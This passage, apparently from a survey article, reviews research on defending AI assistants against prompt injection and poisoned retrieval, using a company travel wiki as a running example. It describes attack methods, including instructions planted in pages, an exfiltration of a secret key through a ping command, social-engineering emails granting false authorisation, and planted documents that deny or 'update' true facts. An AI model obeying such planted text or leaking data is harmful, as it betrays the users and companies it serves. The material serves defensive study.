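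*TrustMI* (2026) directly altered the internal activations of six models. Reducing the models' reliance on tool outputs made planted instructions succeed less often in all six, and the models remained about as good at their ordinary tasks. Reducing only their reliance on the user gave no such protection. In Qwen3.5-9B, it raised the attackers' success rate from 14.3% to 21.2%, perhaps because the model then relied more on tool outputs.

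This suggests that believing a source and obeying it are partly the same thing inside these models. If so, telling a model that finance's page is reliable could also make it more likely to obey instructions on that page. But the result concerns lowering trust rather than raising it, and a written label is a much weaker intervention than changing a model's activations. This would be easy to test directly by putting the same instruction on three copies of a page, labelling one as reviewed and one as unreviewed, leaving the third unlabelled, and counting how often the model obeys in each case.

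### Building the source into the network

An attacker can imitate a written label because the model receives it in the same form as the rest of the text. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues published Provenance-Aware Transformers, a design meant to prevent this. It modifies the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to receive each token's source through a separate input, which nobody can change by writing on a page.

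First, the application gives each token a ring number. Ring 0 is for the operator's instructions, ring 1 for the model's own output, ring 2 for the user's words and other content the company chooses to trust, and ring 3 for untrusted content from outside. The model's software then turns the number into an origin embedding, a list of learned values for that ring, and adds it to the token's ordinary embedding:

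*x*ᵢ = *E*(*t*ᵢ) + *α* × *O*(*r*ᵢ),

where *t*ᵢ is the token, *r*ᵢ is its ring, and *α* is a learned number that controls the strength of the origin signal. Without *α*, later layers could drown the signal out.

The second change affects attention, the step in which the network calculates how much each token should draw on the tokens before it. The design adds a bias that depends on the two tokens' rings:

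*a*ᵢⱼ = (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ)/√*d* + *B*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ).

The first term is the usual attention score, which measures how relevant token *j* is to token *i*. Before the second stage of training, *B* is zero for most pairs of rings, but strongly negative when the model's or the user's tokens attend to ring 3. Because the network turns scores into weights with an exponential function, a hypothetical bias of −5 would multiply an untrusted token's weight by *e*⁻⁵, or about 0.007, before the network rescales the weights to add up to 1.

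Zhang and colleagues added these parts to existing models and trained them in two stages. The first used 105,000 ordinary examples, such as conversations and maths problems, to adapt the models to the ring numbers. The second used about 60,000 examples, 40% of which contained a planted instruction in ring 3. The correct answer was always the one the model should have given without the planted instruction.

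The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against Llama 3 8B. Only the attacks in the first column are of the kind seen in training.

| Defence | SEP | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 21.3% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| Delimiters | 11.7% | 9.0% | 22.4% | 4.1% |
| SecAlign, an earlier training method | 2.0% | 0.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Training without rings | 0.8% | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
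| Training with rings | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from training, since the version without rings also did well. The rings made more difference on unfamiliar attacks, especially for another model, Mistral 7B, where PI-Attack succeeded in 17.8% of attempts without rings and almost none with them. The rings also helped against attackers who could see the model's weights and use them to optimise their text. One such method succeeded 19.7% of the time without rings and 1.6% with them.

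The finished Llama model's resistance to attacks comes mostly from the attention bias. When the researchers set the bias to zero, 72% of the SEP attacks succeeded, more than twice as many as against the original model. The finished Llama model answered ordinary questions about as well as the original, but the finished Mistral model answered them somewhat worse than its original.

Four rings are too few for a workplace assistant because none is meant for text that the assistant should treat as true but not follow as instructions. Under the simplest policy, all retrieved text goes into ring 3, including both finance's reviewed policy and an outsider's ticket. The model suppresses everything in that ring, including the mileage rate the employee asked for. The company could put reviewed pages in ring 2, but that ring also holds the employee's requests, so a sentence on a page would carry the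 same label as the employee's own words. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ring 3 suppresses legitimate content and say that a company could define more rings, but they tested only four.

The training examples also assume very precise labels. Each planted instruction sits inside a ring 2 document, and only the planted words are labelled ring 3. The model therefore learns to ignore words that have already been labelled separately from the text around them. On a wiki, passage-level labels could separate out a sentence that a salesman types into finance's page, but they would fail if a finance employee pasted in the same sentence from a ticket.

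### Is a firm boundary possible?

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that marking data or training models will ever eliminate prompt injection, because models don't inherently distinguish instructions from data. He is even more sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also warns against products whose sellers claim to "stop" prompt injection.

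The experiments mostly support him. Labels and roles make a model more likely to treat text according to its source, and training has a much larger effect, but the model can still mistake text that sounds like the user for the user's own. Provenance-Aware Transformers are the strongest challenge to his view because they give the source a separate channel. But the bias only reduces how much the model draws on untrusted text, so it gives no guarantee like that of a parameterised query.

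A small failure rate matters when many people read the same page. Suppose a planted sentence works 1.5% of the time, independently for each reader, and 100 employees ask questions that retrieve it. The chance that it works at least once is 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78%. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use of a language model. The travel company could probably tolerate that risk in an assistant that only quotes the mileage rate, but not in one that can send anybody's receipts anywhere without asking.

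## What can software outside the model enforce?

An assistant's model can only output a request to send an email. Software around the model sends the email, so it can check each request first and refuse some. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that this software should treat the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The protection then doesn't depend on whether a planted instruction has altered the model's output.

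The software needs a record of what text influenced each proposal to decide which ones to refuse. Information-flow control provides this record by labeling data and updating the labels as the data moves.

### Labels, the join rule and the check

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, puts a label on every message, every tool result and every argument of an action (such as an email's recipient). In the simplest version, the integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. When a model has read several texts, the software can't tell which of them shaped its output, so it assumes that all of them did. The output's label is the join of the input labels, written ⊔:

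*ℓ*(output) = *ℓ*₁ ⊔ *ℓ*₂ ⊔ … ⊔ *ℓ*ₙ.

With two labels, trusted and untrusted, the join is untrusted if any input is untrusted. Costa and colleagues also describe a finer label, which lists everyone who could have written a text. Suppose Anna and Ben can edit one page, and Ben and Carla can edit another. If the model summarizes both, the summary's label is {Anna, Ben, Carla}, the effective writers of the two pages.

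FIDES checks each consequential action against two basic rules just before it happens. The trusted-action rule allows an action only if the model chose it without having read any untrusted text. The permitted-flow rule allows information to go only to people who are allowed to read it. In tests of FIDES, an email had to satisfy only one of the two rules, since a user may want to send a private document to an outsider, and a decision made from trusted text probably reflects the user's wishes.

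In an ordinary assistant, the trusted-action rule soon blocks almost everything. Once the assistant has read one stranger's email, the whole conversation is untrusted, even if the email had no effect on the model's output. *GIF* (2026) proposes measuring how much information flows through a model. That could justify less cautious labels, but the protection would then depend on the measurement being right.

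The check must also cover every way the assistant can act. Claude Code used to ask for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown servers, but it ran "ping", which tests a network connection, without asking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a planted instruction could make Claude Code read a secret key and ping an address containing that key. Looking up the address sent the key to the attacker.

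### Hidden variables and the quarantined model

FIDES avoids most of the blocking by keeping untrusted text away from the planner, the model that chooses actions. It builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarize her three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack.

1. The planner reads her request, which is trusted, and calls the mail tool.
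2. The software compares the label of each returned field with the label of the conversation. The bodies of the emails are untrusted, so it stores them in memory and shows the planner only the names of variables that stand for them. Trusted fields stay visible.
3. The planner asks a second model, the quarantined model, to summarise the hidden text. This model has no tools, so a planted instruction can't make it send anything. The software stores its summary in another untrusted variable.
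4. The planner proposes a Slack message to the colleague, with that variable as the text. The software checks the proposal, inserts the summary and sends the message.

A planted instruction can still ruin the summary, for instance by making the quarantined model return an empty one, but it can't add a recipient because the planner never reads it.

In other tasks, the next step depends on the hidden text. For example, a user may want a calendar entry only if one of the emails requests a meeting. The planner can query the quarantined model for an answer restricted to yes or no, then read it. An attacker may be able to change the answer but can't fit an instruction into a single bit. A choice from a list of *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so a company can decide how much influence to allow. If the planner needs the full text, it can open the variable, but the conversation is untrusted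 from then on.

The paper's formal guarantee covers confidential data that flows directly into an action. Someone who can see which actions the assistant takes may still infer a little about the confidential data.

### Results on AgentDojo

The main test used AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a kind of attack in which the attacker knows the assistant's tools. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner, which reads everything directly, and 21 succeeded against FIDES, because its planner could open a hidden variable and obey what it found. With checks, no attack succeeded against either planner. The researchers didn't count a few cases that AgentDojo scores as successes, such as planted text that made the assistant praise a particular place to visit. Their rules restrict the assistant's actions but not its answers to the user.

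No attack succeeded against either planner, so the remaining difference was how many tasks each could complete. The table shows the share of tasks each completed without an attack, averaged over AgentDojo's four environments.

| Planner | Checks | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 84% | 84% |
| Basic | On | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES | On | 50% | 61% |

Hiding text therefore raised task completion by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, compared with a basic planner under the same checks. But with o1, an unprotected assistant's completion rate was still 23 points higher than that of FIDES. Both models are old, and newer ones should make fewer of the mistakes that made FIDES fail tasks, such as confusing variable names. However, a better model can't complete a task that the rules forbid. Many of the failed banking tasks required the assistant to read a file and follow its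 instructions, which FIDES blocks on purpose.

The labels in this test were also better than a company's would be, because the researchers knew in advance everywhere the attacker could write. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it.

### The 2026 follow-up and CaMeL

Several of the same researchers returned to the lost work in February 2026. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that many agents without such checks stop and ask a person before each consequential action, and that earlier comparisons ignored those interruptions. They measure

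TCR@*k* = the share of tasks completed with at most *k* approvals per task.

The checks let an assistant do more by itself, as measured by TCR@0, the share of tasks an agent completes without asking anyone. With o3-mini, a basic agent that asked before every consequential action reached 24.3%. Adding labels, so that it asked only when an action broke a rule, raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%.

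The paper's own agent, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. Its planner has access to the labels and the rule for each tool, and must give a reason before opening an untrusted variable. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 over the benchmark) and completed nearly as many tasks.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a text before the planner reads it. If an email contains ten things to do, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the endorsement covers the whole text, so if an attacker has added an eleventh item, the software will let that through too. The experiments measured how often an agent interrupts its user. They did not test how well users judge what they are shown, and assumed that people would stop any action caused by an attack.

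CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, closely resembles FIDES. Its planner writes the plan as a program, an interpreter runs the program and enforces the rules, and a quarantined model handles the untrusted text. According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas the FIDES planner can open a variable, though doing so restricts what it can do next. CaMeL's approach is safer but rigid. When another research group ran it on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, it stopped every attack but completed no tasks.

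### A rule for each argument

Suppose a user asks her assistant to summarise a web page and email the summary to her boss. The page's content has to determine the body of the email but should not affect who receives it. A rule that applies to the email as a whole must either block this request or allow the page's content to determine the recipient.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, present PACT, which gives each argument of an action a role. A recipient or web address is a "target", for example, and the text of a message is "content". Each value *v* carries a trust level *τ*(*v*) and the set of sources *O*(*v*) that contributed to it. Before an action, the software requires for every argument *i* that

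*τ*(*vᵢ*) ≥ *mᵢ* and *O*(*vᵢ*) ∩ *Fᵢ* = ∅,

where *mᵢ* is the minimum trust for that role and *Fᵢ* is a set of forbidden sources. The software can also demand further checks. Content may come from a web page, while a target must come from the user or something more trusted. If a value fails, a trusted procedure can certify it for one role only, and its original sources stay on record.

Costa and colleagues had already described a rule that requires a trusted recipient but allows an untrusted message. In their AgentDojo tests, however, the trusted-action rule covered only the decision to use a tool, not the labels of the arguments.

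On AgentDojo, PACT with GPT-4o-mini completed 46.4% of the tasks, compared with 30.9% for CaMeL, and both stopped all 27 attacks. This is good evidence that finer rules let an assistant complete more tasks. The evidence on security is weak, because 24 of the 27 attacks failed against the model even without a defence.

Labeling was again the weak point. On 20 real tools, the automatic version of PACT assigned the right role to 87.1% of arguments and the right provenance to 77.4%. A company could write the roles for its email tool by hand, but it can't label the provenance of every value that way. Fan and colleagues report that the most important remaining error was assigning too much trust to a tool's output. A company makes the same error when it labels its whole wiki trusted.

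AuthGraph, described by Wang, Li and Tian (2026) in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, specifies the permitted source of each important tool argument. A separate model writes a plan from only the user's request and the list of tools, so planted text can't influence it. In their example, a user wants a flight and a hotel, and an attacker puts a false flight code in a hotel listing. The plan requires the code to come from the flight search. The software doesn't find the false code in those results, so it blocks the booking.

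With GPT-4o, AuthGraph cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 40% to 1%, while the share of completed tasks fell only from 79% to 76%. CaMeL completed 53% of tasks in the same test. AuthGraph gives a weaker guarantee, though, because another model decides many cases that a simple text match can't.

A later design, *PACE* (2026), also keeps a separate origin for each argument. It copies the arguments before checking them, so the agent can't change the recipient after the check.

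### The travel page at the gate

All 400 employees can edit the travel page, and one of them asks the assistant, "File my claim as the travel page says." Suppose the software permits an email only if the decision to send it and the recipient's address both come from trusted text. Her request is trusted, so whether the software permits the email depends on whether the page is labeled as trusted.

In the first run, the company has labelled the whole wiki trusted because it is internal.

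1. The assistant fetches the page. The software has no reason to hide it, so the planner reads all of it.
2. The join of her request and the page is trusted.
3. The planner proposes to email her receipts to the address on the page.
4. The decision and the address are both trusted, and the software sends the email.

In the second run, the company labels the page by its least trusted writer. That puts it in the "any employee" tier, which the company treats as untrusted when private documents are involved.

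1. The software hides the page, so the planner doesn't know what the procedure is.
2. If the planner opens the page, the conversation becomes untrusted and the software blocks any email.
3. If the planner instead has the quarantined model extract the address, the conversation stays trusted. The address keeps the page's label, however, and the software blocks the email because of its recipient.

| What the page contains | Wiki labelled trusted | Page labelled by its least trusted writer |
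|---|---|---|
| Finance's real address | Receipts go to finance | Blocked |
| An attacker's address in its place | Receipts go to the attacker | Blocked |
| An added order to forward receipts outside | Permitted if the model obeys | Blocked |

In both runs, the software treats the honest page and the tampered pages the same way, because its decision is a function *g* of the labels. If the real address *a* and the false address *a*′ carry the same labels, then *g*(*ℓ*(*a*)) = *g*(*ℓ*(*a*′)), however elaborate *g* is. In the first run, the software works as designed but enforces the company's mistake. In the second, it protects the receipts, but the employee can't file her claim.

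If the software ignored the labels of arguments, as the trusted-action rule did in the FIDES tests, it would send the email in step 3 of the second run even if the attacker had changed the address to his own. The tests also required an email to satisfy only one of the two email rules, so labeling the wiki as trusted makes the permitted-flow rule irrelevant. Requiring both rules would stop the receipts from leaving the company, but it could also stop an employee from sending a receipt to a hotel to dispute a bill.

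### When the document contains the steps

The employee's request is difficult because the assistant can't plan the job before reading the page. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-dependent. They classed about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks this way, but only 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the office tasks. Following a runbook is also data-dependent, because the steps are in the runbook. That makes it hard for the agent SPA, which completes its plan before any tool runs.

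AuthGraph's planner can mark a step after which it will plan again using what the assistant has read, but the new plan may use only tools from a list fixed beforehand. If that list contains only the wiki search and the email tool, a planted sentence can't cause a bank transfer, but it can still cause the assistant to email the wrong person.

Wang and colleagues treat that last case as outside their system's scope. In their example, a user asks the assistant to invite Alice to a software project using the contact details in a file, and an attacker has put his own address in the file. The system can't distinguish the honest run from the tampered one because both use the same tools and kinds of sources. They argue that the user chose to trust the file and that the assistant stayed within its authority. About 40% of AgentDyn's tasks involve this sort of trust, and the published results leave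 out two successful attacks of this kind from a sample of 60.

This is a defensible definition of what the user authorised, but it doesn't help the travel company much. An employee who says "as the travel page says" means finance's procedure and doesn't know who edited the page this morning. To tell finance's procedure from someone else's edit, the software needs a record of who wrote the address, but AuthGraph's plan records only which tool returned it.

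Finer rules have the same problem when attackers can write to the only possible source. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, consider a user who asks a coding agent to add a suitable software package without naming one, so the name has to come from a public catalogue. A rule that requires the user to supply the name prevents the agent from doing the job, while a rule that accepts names from the catalogue also allows the attacker's package.

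*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) suggests judging an agent on such tasks by comparing it with a reference agent, whereas rules against leaks normally have to spell out, task by task, what the agent may release. The agent is secure if an outsider can't use planted instructions to learn anything about the user's data that he couldn't also have learned through the reference agent, for instance by sending a genuine request. This standard allows for tasks that reveal information even when everyone is honest.

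### Directory, review or confirmation

The travel company has three ways to let the employee file her claim without trusting the whole wiki.

| Remedy | If someone has altered the address | Which genuine procedures still work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look the recipient up in a directory | The assistant ignores the altered address | Those with a listed recipient | The directory must be correct |
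| Use a reviewed revision | The assistant reads the approved address | All that the reviewer approved | The reviewer may miss something |
| Ask the employee to confirm | She has to notice | All of them | She may not know the right address |

With the directory, the company's standing rules send expense claims to a recipient called "travel claims", and the software fetches the address from the finance system, which employees can read but not edit. PACT allows this kind of trusted procedure to certify a value. If the choice of department depends on the page, the quarantined model can choose from a fixed list of, say, eight addresses. A sentence planted in the page then has at most three bits of influence and could send the claim to payroll, but not out of the company.

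A reviewed revision can supply the steps of a procedure, such as which form to attach, which a directory can't. Once finance has approved the revision, the software can label it trusted, and the first run becomes safe as long as the reviewer was careful and the assistant fetches the approved text. Knowing who wrote a revision isn't enough to label it trusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that a verified origin doesn't show whether a text is safe or correct, and so must not raise its trust automatically.

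For expense claims, the company should take the address from the directory and the steps from the reviewed page. Then only unusual cases, such as sending documents to a hotel for the first time, would need confirmation.

### Approval fatigue

Asking users for confirmation needs the least preparation, so products rely on it heavily. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the approved commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that people miss dangerous ones.

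The website Hyrax reports that when Anthropic showed people dangerous commands, they stopped 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model trained to judge commands, stopped 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline over a session. It is a good replacement for an inattentive user, but it still let about one in nine through, and an attacker can look for wording that it misses.

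Attentive people can also lack the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave users too little information, for instance by showing a command without its effect on their files.

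An employee who sees "Send 4 receipts to this address?" has the same difficulty, since she asked the assistant because she didn't know where to send them. The prompt would be more useful if it showed that the address came from the travel page, that a salesman changed it yesterday and that it doesn't match finance's directory. But if the software can detect that mismatch, it could block the email without asking her. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing labels and origins in prompts, and warn that attackers may try to manipulate what people see there.

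Hyrax also mentions that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, but only 3% of single prompts. The difference is consistent with people reading one important question more carefully than many small ones, though plans may also be wrong more often. This is a reason to ask the employee once, before the assistant sends anything, and to show the recipient and attachments with the question.

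### Limiting the damage

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) assumes that some manipulation will succeed. Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu write that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use on people. In one example, an email posing as a follow-up to a restructuring meeting mentions, among ordinary tasks, that the assistant has full authorisation to submit an employee's details to an outside address. This attack worked in 50% of tests. Filters usually miss such emails because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

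An assistant is like a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to her, and the company knows she will sometimes believe them, so it limits the refunds she can give and has other systems flag suspicious messages. An attack on an assistant needs a source, meaning text through which the attacker can influence it, and a sink, meaning an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. A company that can't make the source safe can still restrict the sink.

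ChatGPT's Safe Url feature is designed to detect when the assistant is about to send something it learned in the conversation to a third party, for example inside a web address. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the assistant to find another way. OpenAI says in its post that this is rarely necessary because the model usually refuses first, so users shouldn't see enough of these prompts to start ignoring them. The post gives no figures for how often Safe Url misses a leak.

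A limit for each user may be too weak when an attack comes from a shared page. If the assistant may send refund requests for up to 500 euros per employee without approval, and 100 employees read the altered travel page, the attacker can collect 50,000 euros without exceeding any individual limit. The travel company also needs limits across all its employees. The software could hold the first few emails to any address that is new to the company, and alert finance when several employees' assistants start sending receipts to the same new address.

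## What if the planted text states falsehoods and gives no instructions?

An attacker can change the receipts address on the travel page without giving the assistant any instructions. Even an assistant that never obeys retrieved text will then give the attacker's address to an employee who asks where to send her receipts. The assistant needs some way to judge whether the address is correct, or at least whether the person who wrote it had the authority to say where receipts go.

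### False facts in a database

*Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested false data that contained no instructions, using a code knowledge graph in production use. A knowledge graph stores things as nodes and the relations between them as links. This one had about 42 million nodes for functions, packages and other parts of a company's software, and AI agents queried it through a tool.

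In the main scenario, an agent had to find out whether a function was protected against SQL injection. Before the attack, it found no protection in the graph and answered that it couldn't confirm any. The researchers then added three nodes describing a chain of functions, including one that supposedly cleaned the user's input before it reached the database but didn't exist in the code. The agent traced the chain correctly and concluded that the risk appeared to be under control.

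The researchers put a yes-or-no version of the question to nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 30 times each. One trial timed out, and the models accepted the false claim in the other 269. Six of those replies, all from Claude Sonnet 4.6, contained caveats. Under stricter scoring, that model's acceptance rate was 80% and the others' was 100%. The models also accepted a fake "latest version" of a software package in all 270 trials of that claim.

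These figures reflect less badly on the models than they seem to, because the models had only one source, it looked normal, and the question asked for a verdict. A human analyst might well have given the same answer, though the researchers didn't test any. When they asked three of the models for a general analysis of the function's security, acceptance fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But an employee who asks where to send her receipts wants an address, so her question is closer to the request for a verdict.

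More convincing forgeries also succeeded more often. A node with a suspicious name fooled none of the three models tested, while one with a plausible name and a few wrong details fooled them in 15% to 32% of trials. A node that followed the company's naming conventions fooled them every time. The models mostly resisted planted examples of insecure code, which they could recognise as bad practice regardless of what the graph contained. A plausible but false email address can't be recognised this way.

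GPT-5.1 rejected the false data in all 30 trials when the researchers pasted it into the prompt, and accepted it in all 30 when it came through a tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o accepted it almost every time either way. A company that tests its assistant by pasting a doctored page into a chat window could therefore see it reject false data that it would accept from its search tool.

### Which defences worked

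The simplest effective defence was to make the tool's connection to the graph read-only. Any signed-in user had been able to write to the database through the tool, and this change blocked that without relying on a model's judgment. Other routes stayed open, such as the software that fills the graph. A read-only connection would protect the travel page less, because employees edit the page through the wiki, and the company wants them to.

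System prompt warnings that told models to verify every tool response independently had no measurable effect. The models acknowledged the warnings in their reasoning but still accepted the false data.

When asked a follow-up question about whether any of the data might be unreliable, the models doubted genuine data as often as false data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected both every time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected each 73% of the time. Asking whether an attacker had planted one particular node worked far better, catching 97% to 100% of cases when the data came through a tool. But that question names the false node, which a defender would usually have to find first.

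Showing the model an earlier copy of the graph helped against added nodes, since it could see that the protective function had only just appeared. It didn't help when the attacker changed a property of an existing node. Even with both versions in view, three models accepted the change in 97% to 100% of trials, because properties change routinely in software work. The altered receipts address is also a changed property, and a history that shows one address on Monday and another on Tuesday is as consistent with an honest update as with an attack.

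Letting the models cross-check the claim worked better. When three models had a second tool that searched the actual source code, where the protective function was missing, acceptance fell from 100% to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and to 25% for GPT-5-mini. Most often the models pointed out the contradiction and recommended an investigation. The exact rates are uncertain because each model had at most ten trials, but the drop is too large to be luck.

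The second source has to be one that would certainly contain the fact if it were true. In an earlier run, the agent could check the graph against the company's work items, which contained nothing about the protective function. It dismissed the gap because "not all code changes are tracked in work items", a reasonable assumption. For the receipts address, finance's own directory would be a good second source, since a wiki page could omit the address even if it were correct.

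### False documents

The travel page is a document, not a graph entry, so experiments with false documents are closer to its case. The best-known early attack is PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues. *TRIS* (2026) explains that one part of each planted text gets it retrieved, and can simply repeat the expected question, while another part argues for the wrong answer. With five such texts per question, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that a planted text that closely resembles the question can also do damage before the model reads anything, by pushing genuine evidence out of the few passages the system retrieves.

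Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, allowed the attacker only one text of at most 100 words, which is closer to a single wiki edit. Earlier attackers usually avoided mentioning the correct answer, in case it triggered the model's existing knowledge. *DenialRAG* states the correct answer and argues that it is mistaken. If a season of a television series has 23 episodes and the attacker wants the model to answer 24, the text calls 23 a misconception and attributes it to old summaries that counted a two-part finale as one episode.

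They compared this with a single PoisonedRAG text, which just asserts the wrong answer, and with CorruptRAG, an attack that presents the correct answer as out of date. The table shows success rates averaged over three sets of 100 questions.

| Model | Asserts the wrong answer | Denies the correct answer | Calls the correct answer outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 90% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 52% | 52% |
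| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 40% | 79% |

The scoring probably overstates these rates somewhat, because an attack counted as a success if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the reply. Even a reply stating that the figure 24 was wrong would have counted.

GPT-5.5 was the most resistant of the four to a flat denial, but it was almost twice as vulnerable to a claimed update. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a model can check a contradiction against what it learned in training, but not whether something has changed since. If that is right, models are especially vulnerable to false company facts. A model never learned finance's address in training, for example, so any new address looks like an update.

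The same problem weakens several defences. AstuteRAG, one of the five they tested, has the model compare the retrieved passages with its own knowledge. It cut DenialRAG's success rate to 8% on all three question sets with GPT-5.2, but the rate stayed at 60% or more with GPT-5-mini. RobustRAG, another of the five, splits the passages into groups and takes a vote on the answer. DenialRAG still succeeded in 3% to 42% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. For the receipts address, the model has no knowledge of its own to compare with the passages, and if only the travel page gives the address, the vote has no competing answer.

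### Honest pages that are out of date

A page can also mislead an assistant without any attacker. If the mileage rate changed in January, a page that finance wrote and a second person approved before then would list the wrong rate but keep its top trust tier.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the official answer had changed. They took questions a model answered correctly without a document, gave it one genuine but outdated document, and counted how often its answer became wrong. On medical questions this happened 30% of the time with a Llama model and 37% with a Qwen model. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Many companies give their assistants a similar rule, to answer from company documents,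 and they have good reason to, because models in the same study followed up-to-date documents 97% to 100% of the time.

Stronger models were also vulnerable. GPT-5.5 gave the current answer to most of the medical questions, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers.

The models' answers changed little when the researchers kept an old document fixed and changed only the supposed date of the question, so that the document was valid in one version and superseded in the other. When the prompt stated explicitly when the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. For a wiki, this suggests that "valid until 31 December" or "replaced by the 2027 rates" helps much more than the date of the last edit.

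The search step doesn't solve this problem by itself. If a policy changes from 30 days to 60, a similarity search rates the two versions as nearly identical, as *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes. Ahmed and colleagues tried ranking results partly by date, which reduced the errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were right but could favour the outdated document when they were wrong.

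Ranking by date has a worse drawback on a wiki that anyone can edit: it usually favors the attacker's edit, because that edit is the newest. A rule that prefers recent text would help the assistant drop last year's mileage rate, but it would also make the assistant more likely to use a false address added this morning. An expiry notice has the same weakness if anyone may write one, since an attacker could declare finance's page obsolete and point to his own. So the company has to decide who may declare a page out of date.

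### Weighing sources by reliability

One common proposal is to give each kind of source a reliability score and let it affect the ranking. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple version on 120 health documents. They multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its source:

score(*q*, *d*) = sim(*q*, *d*) × *λ*(*s*),

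where *q* is the question, *d* the document and *λ*(*s*) the weight of its source type *s*. Peer-reviewed research got 0.95, user-written posts 0.40 and AI-generated text 0.30.

The share of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 48% to 72%, but the share of planted false documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose on two of the ten questions. The test favoured the method because every false document was correctly labelled as a low-rated type. An attacker who could get a false document labelled as a higher-rated type would avoid the penalty.

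The weights do little to keep false text from reaching the model. Suppose finance's page has a weight of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.6, and an attacker's lookalike page has a weight of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.95. Multiplying weight by similarity gives scores of 0.54 and 0.475. Finance's page ranks first, but the model usually receives about five passages, so it will probably read the false one too. If the attacker edits finance's page instead, the false address gets finance's weight.

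Having the model judge which documents to trust has also had little effect so far. In a small trial in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model rated how trustworthy the retrieved documents were before rewriting its answers. Its score on a test of truthfulness went from 85.03 to 85.19.

Models favour some sources over others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables with conflicting information about a fictional person or thing, and varied only the named source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. But when the researchers showed the social media user's table twice, all 13 models switched from the government's table to the repeated one.

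### Copies and confirmation

In the repetition test, the second table came from the same user and contained nothing new. When a single table appeared under two users' names, the models still preferred the government's version. So the models responded more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it. Telling them to assess credibility and disregard repetition reduced the effect but mostly didn't restore their original ranking. Retraining one small model worked better, cutting the bias by up to 79%. These results come from multiple-choice questions on open models of up to 72 billion parameters, so stronger models that reason before answering may do better.

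An assistant that treats agreement between copied wiki pages as confirmation would make the same mistake. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) proposes grouping retrieved records before passing them to the model, so that several versions of one claim don't each count as new evidence. This works only if the software can identify which records belong together, and pasting text between pages often obscures that.

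Suppose 2% of pages give a wrong address. If two pages got their addresses independently, the chance that both are wrong is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, and the chance that they give the same wrong address is even lower. If one page copied the other, the chance that both are wrong is 2%, and more copies don't lower it.

Against an attacker, independence has to mean more than separate authorship. Two documents *a* and *b* confirm each other only if nobody could have changed both:

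*W*(*a*) ∩ *W*(*b*) = ∅,

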